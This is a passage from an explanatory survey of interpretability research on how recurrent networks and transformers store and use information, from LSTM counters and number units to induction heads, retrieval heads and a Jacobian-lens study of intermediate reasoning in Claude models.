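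The evidence for counterweights comes from only one true-or-false task and one older circuit. The new doses also lay between those already used, so other smooth curves might fit as well. Real backups may still exist elsewhere. To detect them, researchers can ablate several parts together, or restore parts one at a time in a corrupted run. If two parts are redundant, restoring either one is enough to bring the behaviour back.

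### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues tested whether the layer where patching locates a fact is the best place to change it. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and located facts with causal tracing, a form of patching that adds random noise to the name of a prompt's subject. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time and measured how much the probability recovered.

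The test used ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of a single layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. For GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default, because tracing gave strong effects in the early layers on average. If tracing were a good guide to where to edit, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing located there. Over 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and edit success was −0.13, slightly in the wrong direction, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

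Edits with ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted success poorly for other editing methods whose success varied more, and for related tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. It predicted success best when the researchers made the editing task resemble tracing, by training the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

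Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit at one can override what the others contribute. Tracing may therefore correctly locate the information during a run, even if editing a different layer works just as well. This weakens a common form of validation, in which researchers edit the part they have identified and take success as proof that they found the right one, because the edit might have worked equally well elsewhere. Hase and colleagues tested short factual sentences on two fairly small models, so the gap between where tracing finds information and where edits work may be different for other kinds of behaviour.

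Activation patching identifies where a signal takes effect during a run, which can be far from the weights that produce it. *Weight Patching* (2026) proposes copying weights between two related models to find the source of a behaviour.

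## How do LSTMs and other recurrent networks use their memory?

Hao wrote a counter into an LSTM by hand, but trained recurrent networks must learn their own ways to use a fixed-size state. Researchers have worked out several of these in detail. Many of the findings date from 2015 to 2020 and come from networks small enough to study one unit at a time. Some are based only on observing the state, and others on decoding it or intervening on it.

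### Cells that track quotation marks

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured the text by the value of one memory cell at a time. One cell started each line high and fell with every character until the line ended. Others were active inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if".

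During training, error signals travelled back through only 100 characters, yet the quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. The researchers suspect that it learned from shorter quotations and then generalised. If nothing refreshes the cell, it needs a forget gate of about 0.997 to keep even half of its content for that long.

Only about 5% of the cells were readable, by Karpathy's estimate, and the evidence that the network used them is indirect. The LSTM beat a model that sees only the previous 20 characters, with a clear advantage on line breaks and closing brackets, which depend on text further back. So the LSTM did use distant information, but Karpathy and colleagues did not switch off the readable cells to see whether this advantage disappeared.

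The networks were also bad at some simple uses of memory. If an LSTM failed to predict the letters of a name such as Mary, it almost always failed in the same way when the name appeared again a few words later.

*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) inspected a gated recurrent unit (GRU) cell by cell. It concluded that this method rarely supports definite or quantitative claims and gets less useful as networks grow.

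### Counters

Counting is easier to study because Hao's network already shows how an LSTM cell can do it, by keeping its gates open. A GRU updates its state differently:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + zₜ · uₜ

Here u is a candidate value between −1 and 1, and the gate z determines how much of it replaces the old state. The new state is a weighted average of the two, so it stays between −1 and 1. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav conclude in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) that an LSTM cell, unlike a GRU unit, can count without limit.

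They tested this by training networks with ten units to accept strings of n a's followed by exactly n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to n = 256. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many from n = 39 on, well within its training range. The LSTM classified 100% of random test strings correctly, and the GRU 87%. When the researchers plotted the LSTM's cells, the value of one cell rose with each a and fell with each b.

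Beyond n = 256, the LSTM rejected correct strings and accepted those with one extra b. Weiss and colleagues explain that its gates are not completely open, so a cell might go up by 0.99 for each a but down by only 0.98 for each b. With these values, 98 a's raise the cell to 97.02, and it takes 99 b's to bring it back to zero, which matches the network's errors. Nobody overwrote the counter to test this, so the evidence is still observation combined with theory. But it is stronger than the evidence for the quotation cell because the proposed mechanism also explains the errors.

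### Sentiment as a position on a line

Networks that classify reviews as positive or negative do a looser kind of counting. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained four types of recurrent network on this task. Plots of individual units looked impossible to interpret, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the network's whole hidden state.

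The researchers then searched for fixed points, which are states that the update leaves almost unchanged when the input is zero. They found about 500 in each network, lying along a curve that runs from negative to positive. This arrangement is called a line attractor. "Amazing" pushes the state towards one end and "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words barely move it. When the researchers started an LSTM in a random state and gave it no input, the state nearly stopped moving within a few steps.

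To find out how long the network remembers a word, they approximated the update near each fixed point by a linear one. Along each characteristic direction, a displacement then shrinks by a factor λ at every step. The time constant

τ = |1 / ln |λ||

is the number of words after which 37% of it remains. For an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, τ was about 1,000 words in the slowest direction and about 100 in the next two. An average review has about 175 words, so at the end the slowest direction still holds 84% of the first word's effect, and the next two hold about 17%. The slowest direction runs along the curve of fixed points, which is why evidence adds up there.

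This evidence comes from analysing the update rule, without any ablation. The linear approximation was about 10% off for a single step, but the errors built up over a review, and it classified reviews much less well than the real network. Adding up positive and negative words also can't explain how a network handles "not bad". On these datasets, though, word order may not matter much. A classifier that ignores it scored 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and 88.5% on IMDB film reviews, against 86.9% for the LSTM.

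*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied negation with an artificial task in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. A GRU trained on this task again had a line attractor, which is a line of stable states. It carried the effects of the two words along other directions, where activity faded quickly. With more than two classes, a line is not enough. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the stable states for N classes form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four.

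### Two units for singular and plural

An English verb must agree with its subject in number, however many words separate them. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used ablation to find where an LSTM stores the subject's number. Their model had two layers of 650 units each and was trained only to predict words in Wikipedia text. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the model still preferred the correct verb form.

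Unit 776 stood out for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet … | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets … | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet … | 99.2% | 63.7% | little change |
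| The boy near the cars kindly greets … | 91.2% | little change | 54.0% |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet … | 99.3% | 79.2% | little change |
| The boys greet … | 100% | little change | little change |

Each ablation hurt only sentences whose subject had the matching grammatical number, so general damage from setting a unit to zero is an unlikely explanation. The gate activity is also consistent with each unit carrying the subject's number to the verb. The unit stores the number when the subject arrives, and then its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate stays nearly shut until the verb.

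The last row shows that the model doesn't need the two long-range units when subject and verb are close together. To find out what it uses instead, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appears, then tested it on later words. It worked for a few words but gave the opposite answer once another noun appeared. These short-range units store the number of the latest noun, whatever its role in the sentence. The researchers identified ten of them, and ablating all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences. The long-range units almost always held the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb, possibly because the short-range units outweighed them.

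The number units need a signal that controls when they store and release information. The researchers found unit 1150 by decoding from the model's activity how deeply each word was nested in the grammar of its sentence. The unit's cell state stays positive from the subject to the verb, even when two other nouns and verbs come between them, and then drops abruptly. Its weights to the forget gates of both number units are exceptionally positive, and its weights to their input gates are exceptionally negative. While it is active, the number units keep their content, and new nouns don't overwrite it.

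The evidence for this controlling role is weaker than for the number units. Ablating all the syntax-tracking units together lowered accuracy on most of the sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb. But when units were ablated one at a time, only ablating 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy to about chance, so unit 1150 is probably not the only unit with this role.

### A sequence stored by scale

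The singular and plural units were easy to find because each stored its information in a separate place. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a network that stores several items in the same place. They trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then write them out, receiving each written symbol as the next input. A GRU with a state of only 64 numbers reproduced 97% of the sequences perfectly.

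A memory of one number can show how the small networks do this. A counts as +1 and B as −1. The memory adds the first letter's value at full size, the second at 0.4 of its size and the third at 0.16, so ABA gives 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. The researchers' own toy model also uses a factor of 0.4.

| String | State | String | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1.56 | BAA | −0.44 |
| AAB | 1.24 | BAB | −0.76 |
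| ABA | 0.76 | BBA | −1.24 |
| ABB | 0.44 | BBB | −1.56 |

Every string has a different value, so we can recover the string from its value. For example, 0.76 is positive, and the second and third letters together contribute at most 0.56, so the first letter must be A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second letter is B. Adding back 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because each letter becomes readable only after the previous one has been peeled off.

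A linear probe can read the first letter from the state's sign, but the second letters, from the highest state to the lowest, are A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B, so no single cut-off separates A from B. The best cut-off gets the second letter right for six of the eight strings, and the best one for the third letter gets only five right.

Interventions that rely on a separate direction for each letter also fail, because all three letters lie along the same direction. If we copy the state of BAB into a run on ABA, all three letters change. To change only the second letter of ABA from B to A, we have to add the difference between A and B, which is 2, multiplied by the second letter's scale, 0.4. Adding this 0.8 gives 1.56, the state of AAA.

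In the real GRUs, each symbol has a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its position in the sequence determines the scale. The researchers tested three hypotheses about how the networks store sequences. The first was that each position has its own directions, the second that each pair of neighbouring symbols does, and the third that the scale encodes the position. For each hypothesis, they tried to change chosen symbols in the stored sequence and checked whether the network then wrote exactly the intended sequence.

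| Numbers in the state | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap directions for single positions | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap directions for neighbouring pairs | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Add a scaled difference | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Probe that peels off one symbol at a time | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

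The first three rows are interventions and the last two are decoding. A probe with a hidden layer, the kind that worked on Othello boards, got only 4% of the sequences right at size 64. Making the probe more powerful is therefore not enough, and the probe that succeeded here had the right structure built in.

The gates explain the difference between small and large networks. In the largest GRU, the gates shut sharply, one group of units after another, so each symbol stays in its own part of the state. In the small GRU, all the gates close gradually and together, and each new symbol enters at a smaller scale than the last. This scaling requires only 30 directions, while giving each symbol a separate direction in each position would require about 300.

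The search for directions can work on small networks, as the researchers showed with GRUs of the same size that did not receive their own output while writing. Without that feedback, a network can't subtract what it has just written, so storage by scale is no use to it. In these networks, swapping directions for pairs worked 95% of the time at size 64.

The third row of the table needs more caution because adding a scaled difference also worked in the largest networks, which keep positions in separate directions. Success with that intervention therefore doesn't prove that a network stores its sequence by scale. The case that the small GRUs do so also depends on the other two hypotheses failing.

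Csordás and colleagues present the result as a counterexample to the strong claim that networks represent everything as directions. The counterexample is convincing but narrow, because the network can read the code only in a fixed order, and they found it only in small GRUs on an artificial task. They suspect that large language models are under similar pressure to save space but did not test any.

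### A plan on a grid

Recurrent networks can also store information about their future actions. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, without any built-in planning procedure. It solved 4.7% more puzzles when it processed the first view of the board ten times before moving, which suggested that it was using the extra time to plan.

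In 2025, researchers used probes to find information about future moves in the network's state. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then showed that much of this information can be read without a probe. The network has three LSTM layers, and each layer's state consists of 32 grids, called channels, with one entry for every square of the board. In a channel for "right", a high value on a square means that a box there will later be pushed right. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as path channels, which hold the planned routes of the boxes and the player. Some path channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later moves, so two boxes can have plans that cross the same square at different times.

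To test these labels, they erased what a channel had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute the channel's value from the latest view of the board. The channel could still react to the board but could no longer store a plan. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The groups differ in size, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. This method also keeps activations closer to their normal range than setting them to zero would.

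In a second test, the researchers rewrote the plan to make the player take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels, compared with 82.5% for an earlier method based on probes. With the player's own channels, it worked in only 53.2% of cases. They say this is because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

The weights show how the plan grows. Suppose a box is in column 3 of a row and its target is in column 6, so it needs pushes to the right from columns 3, 4 and 5. One set of weights marks column 3 because the box is there, and column 5 because a push from there reaches the target. Other weights then extend the path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two ends meet in column 4. Weights for turning a corner are smaller, so paths go straight where they can. Walls add negative values, and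 the same weights carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4 to stabilise longer paths, it solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. The older studies lack this kind of evidence, where researchers change the mechanism itself and get the effect they expected, but here it comes from a single large puzzle. They also found path channels and path-extending weights in four other networks trained in the same way. Some of the network remains unexplained, including 21 channels with no pattern they could find.

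### Is a log of the memory an explanation?

Some designs keep part of the memory outside the recurrent state. In a differentiable neural computer, a controller network writes vectors into the cells of a separate memory and reads them back later. Reads and writes are explicit operations, so software can log each one.

La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, turns this log into an explanation. A simplified version of the design records which input went into which memory cell and which cells the network read, then uses this record to rank the inputs by importance. On the Story Cloze Test, where the model chooses an ending for a short story, the method uses the log to score the relevance of each earlier sentence.

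Hao's fourth network reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. Its state works as a stack. Each opening bracket is added on top, and each closing bracket removes the top one. After ( [ ( the stack holds all three brackets with a round one on top, so the answer is a round closing bracket. A log of additions and removals fully explains this answer, because each entry is a single bracket and the output depends only on the top one.

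When the controller is trained, the memory log does not necessarily show which sentences affected the output. The vector the controller writes may combine the current sentence with earlier ones, so a log entry that lists one sentence can be incomplete. If the controller is itself recurrent, information can also reach the output through its own state, bypassing the logged memory. And a network can read a cell without using its contents, just as an attention head can give a large weight to a token that contributes almost nothing.

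The log therefore accurately records where the network read from memory, but its ranking of inputs still needs testing. La Rosa tests the ranking by giving the model a single sentence (the highest-ranked, the lowest-ranked or a random one) and comparing its answers with those for the full story. This measures whether a sentence is sufficient for the answer. To test whether it is necessary, we could erase the memory cell that stores the sentence just before the network reads that cell.

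## How do transformers use what they have read?

A recurrent network has to discard some information from earlier tokens before it processes the later ones that determine what is needed. A transformer can instead keep information about each earlier token in a cache, but at each new token its attention heads have to find the right entry, sometimes among many thousands. If the answer takes several steps to compute, the model also has to keep the results of the early steps until later layers use them.

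### Continuing a pattern

If B follows A in a text and A appears again later, a transformer tends to predict B next. Two attention heads in different layers together produce this behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism, which the table traces on the sequence A B C A.

| Position | Token | What the first head adds | Match for "came after A"? |
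|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | B | "came after A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "came after B" | no |
| 4 | A | "came after C" | no |

The first head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. At position 4, where A appears again, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, computes a query that amounts to "came after A". The key at position 2 matches because B follows A there, so the induction head attends to B, copies its identity and raises the score of B as the next token. A model with only one layer can't have an induction head, because the key for B would contain nothing about the token before it.

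The mechanism works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by giving a model a random series of tokens twice. They count a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesizes that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which it defines as a model predicting later tokens of a text better than earlier ones. It measures this by comparing the prediction loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Literal copying could not explain all of this improvement, but heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones might explain much more of it.

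"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In-context learning improved sharply at the same point early in training when induction heads formed, and changes to the architecture that shifted one also shifted the other. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, so something else that develops at the same time could be responsible for the improvement.

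*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds ablations in somewhat larger models, which had to learn artificial token sequences from context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but still beat chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop. The evidence is strong for artificial sequences, but learning a new task from a few examples in ordinary language may require more than induction heads.

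*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies why induction heads take time to form. In its simplified transformer, the training time they need grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the training time.

### Finding a sentence in a long text

An induction head finds its target by the token that came before it, but a question about a long document gives the model a less exact clue. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies this with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model a question about it. In the paper's example, the hidden sentence says that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

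While the model writes its answer, the researchers check which input token receives each head's largest attention weight. If that token is in the hidden sentence and is also the one the model is writing, they count it as copied. A head's retrieval score is

score = number of the sentence's tokens the head copied / number of tokens in the sentence

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Over about 600 tests per model, only 3 to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1, and 45 to 73% scored exactly zero. Further training hardly changed which heads scored high. The scores of a base model and of models trained further from it had a correlation above 0.8, even when developers had extended the context length or trained the model for chat.

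The dispute over attention weights showed that high weights alone would not establish that these heads matter, so Wu and colleagues disabled them. Disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the test to below 50, while disabling random heads did much less harm. A model missing only some of its retrieval heads might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park, and when all of them were disabled it wrote a fluent but false answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

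Copying failed without these heads, as expected, since the researchers had selected them for copying. Their tests on other tasks are more informative. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads lowered the accuracy score by 9.2% and 23.1% in two settings. Disabling them also hurt reasoning when the model wrote out its steps, but made little difference when it answered the same kinds of question directly. A model that writes out its reasoning has to keep using information from the question and its own earlier steps, whereas a direct answer can come from knowledge in the weights.

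In some failures, retrieval heads were also active but copied from an irrelevant sentence. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score counts only literal copying. A head that finds the right passage for the model to paraphrase could therefore score zero.

### Keeping track of who has what

Suppose a text says that Ann loves pie and Ben loves jam. To answer "Who loves jam?", the model must have connected jam with Ben, which researchers call binding.

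*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about short stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model labels characters, objects and contents by their order of appearance. At the word "beer", it stores the labels for the first character and the first object. A question about Bob and the bottle brings up the same two labels, and attention matches them with the copies stored at "beer". The model then retrieves a third label, for the first of the contents, and uses it in a second lookup to retrieve the word "beer".

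The researchers call each of these lookups a lookback. The model puts one copy of a reference beside the information and another where it will need that information. Attention later matches the two copies, which lets the model retrieve the information. An induction head works similarly, using "came after A" as the reference.

Order labels work well for short lists, so an explanation based on order alone would have passed most tests on them. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found that the labels become unreliable for items in the middle of longer lists, where models rely more on two other routes. One finds Ben through "jam", the word bound to him, and the other uses a pointer directly to "Ben". All three routes normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers intervened to make them point to different names. Across nine models and ten tasks, they found a consistent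 mixture of the three routes, and a causal model that included all three predicted the language models' output distributions with 95% agreement.

### Following a state that changes

Facts in a text can also change. If someone shuffles three cups, the model has to work out each cup's final position from the swaps alone. A recurrent network can update the order after every swap. A transformer can't do this for a long series in one pass, because each update would need at least one layer and the number of layers is fixed.

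Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to compute the final order of objects after a series of such rearrangements. The models learned one of two methods. The first, an associative scan, combines neighbouring steps into larger ones. For example, the order ABC might go through four swaps: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 1 and 3. The first two swaps together move the front item to the back, and the last two move the back item to the front. These two moves cancel, so the final order is ABC. Combining in pairs takes two rounds for four swaps and three for eight, so the number of layers needed grows slowly with the number of swaps.

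Models that learned the second method began by computing whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which halves the possibilities. After four swaps of three cups, only ABC, BCA and CAB remain, and a scan then picks the right one. Models that used the scan alone tended to learn faster and do better on longer series of swaps. Li, Guo and Andreas could push a model towards either method by first training it on a suitable intermediate task.

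All these models were trained on the task itself, so a general-purpose model may use a different method for a story about moving objects. The experiments do show that a transformer can track a state without carrying it forward one step at a time, and that two models trained on the same task can do this differently.

### Reading the steps in between

A model must first identify the animal as a spider to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The logit lens sometimes reveals such intermediate words, but it assumes that middle layers represent a word the same way the last layer does. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects for differences between the layers' representations.

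Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a derivative. If we change the residual stream h slightly at layer ℓ and position t, the stream at the final layer also changes, at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. The researchers average it over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text:

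J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the output matrix, and the result ranks every token in the vocabulary. If J_ℓ left h_ℓ unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0). The output matrix uses the second number as the score for "spider", and later layers, on average, add the first number to the second. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to (1, 0), which gives "spider" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first accounts for the later layers by turning (1, 0) into (1, 1), so the score becomes 1.

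Averaging matters because the derivative from a single prompt would mix a concept's usual connection to a word with its special role in that prompt. Including later positions matters too, and versions of the lens that ignore them did only slightly better than the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives the example of "Michael Jordan". A model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reads the name, though the word is unlikely to come next and may appear only several words later.

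Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of all points that a model can reach by adding together a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. Without this limit, the J-space would include almost every activation, because there are more tokens than dimensions. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder lies outside it. The component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations.

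### Holding a thought while copying a sentence

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at several layers, although the model wrote only the sentence. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared at middle layers and "seven" at later ones.

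Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared. Concepts the model was told to ignore appeared less often than concepts it was told to think about, but more often than concepts that weren't mentioned. In a stricter test with 40 concepts, the model failed to keep a forbidden concept out of its J-space in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of these trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the same model before its training as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues consider it speculative to conclude that the model noticed its own failure, because the instruction could have produced these words whether or not the model failed.

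How much the J-space holds depends on how one counts. About 25 vectors are typically active at once, but many of them belong to the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were visible at any point across all the middle layers combined, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category was visible after the first few words, including words the model had not read yet. When the category changed, for example from animals to colours, the old words disappeared within a few tokens.

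### Changing a step changes the answer

A word that appears on the lens might accompany the model's reasoning without affecting it, like the idle cell in Hao's network. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of an activation lay along the J-lens vectors for two concepts, swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

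They repeated this on 50 two-step questions. The answer that fitted the new concept became the top prediction for 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and for 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A single swap could also change the answers to different kinds of question. Replacing France with China made the model give China's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and failed most often when the original concept had barely shown up on the lens.

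The researchers also needed to show that the J-space component was responsible, because most of a concept's representation lies outside J-space. They estimated each concept's direction from average activations, without using the lens, then split it into the parts inside and outside J-space and swapped each part separately. In the naming task, the model selects an item internally, such as a sport, and then names it.

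| What they swapped | Naming task: new item among top five predictions | Two-step questions: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the two-step questions, the J-space component typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance in the concept's direction, but it produced most of the effect. The last row shows that the rest of the representation changed some answers, mostly because later layers used it to write the new concept into the J-space.

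Nanda considers another explanation for the swaps. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the request for a capital and arrive at Paris without ever identifying France. If so, swapping France should work about as well as swapping Paris at the same layers. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at clearly earlier layers than swapping the answer, which favours real two-step reasoning. Nanda replicated the main findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but the two swaps were similarly effective on some prompts, so some apparent two-step answers may still be shortcuts.

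Arithmetic provides the clearest evidence that transformers work in ordered steps. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared at successively later layers, and patching located the steps at the same depths.

### Suppressing the J-space

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a range of layers. They left in place the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning more than its choice of the next token.

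The model still wrote fluent text. Even under the heaviest ablation, it did about as well as before at judging sentiment and grammar, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller, unablated Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

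Smaller experiments show the same division within a single text. While Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the model seems to have at least two routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only one.

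Counting characters gave a similar result. To break lines at the right width, the model has to track their length, but no numbers appeared in its J-space while it did so. When the model was asked for the length, numbers appeared, and changing the forties to sixties moved the answer from 46 to 65. The same change did not affect where the model broke its lines.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks the model can still do without the J-space as automatic and the others as flexible. I find this division less clear than it sounds. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. Yet without it, the model's scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell below Haiku 4.5's. Losing the J-space apparently harms the ability to produce a fact more than the ability to choose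 one from a list. The researchers also suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space, but this would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need it true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it.

### Where the lens fails

Every J-lens vector belongs to one token, so the lens has no single entry for a concept such as "prompt injection", which takes two tokens. The readout is also an unordered list. It may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, so the lens can't replace the studies of binding. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts.

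In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Either these layers contain no concepts in a form the model could put into words, or the layers are too far from the output for the averaged Jacobian to read the concepts in them. A test that doesn't depend on the lens gives some support to the first possibility. When the input vectors for two countries were blended, activations in the early layers changed smoothly with the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, they settled sharply on one country or the other. So something changes at about the depth where the lens becomes readable, but earlier layers could still contain readable content.

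The lens may also work only in some models. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. The replication computed the Jacobians from only 30 text sequences, but that probably doesn't explain the failure, since using 150 hardly changed the result and Nanda reports that ten short prompts seem to be enough. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than the models on which the method succeeded, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space depends on model size.

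Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the training texts contribute very noisy derivatives, which spoil an average that counts all positions equally. To reduce this noise, their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also uses layer-wise relevance propagation in the backward pass and filters out meaningless tokens. They report, as an early result, that J++ reveals intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens, though its output is still a ranking of single tokens.

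### Is it a working memory?

Nanda uses "working memory" to mean a place where the model stores intermediate results during a single pass. He considers the evidence for such a place overwhelming, but regards the J-space as only an approximation to it. The term fits well in this sense. For example, an early layer writes "spider", a later layer uses it to find the number of legs, and researchers can change the answer by changing what the early layer wrote.

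In people, working memory also keeps information available over time. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare the J-space with the brain, where recurrent loops keep a thought active. A transformer has no such loops within a forward pass, and it doesn't need to keep a fact active from one token to the next because it can retrieve the fact from its cache. When "shark" disappears from the J-space after a list moves on to colours, the model can still retrieve the word from its cache, whereas a person who has lost a word from working memory has no such record.

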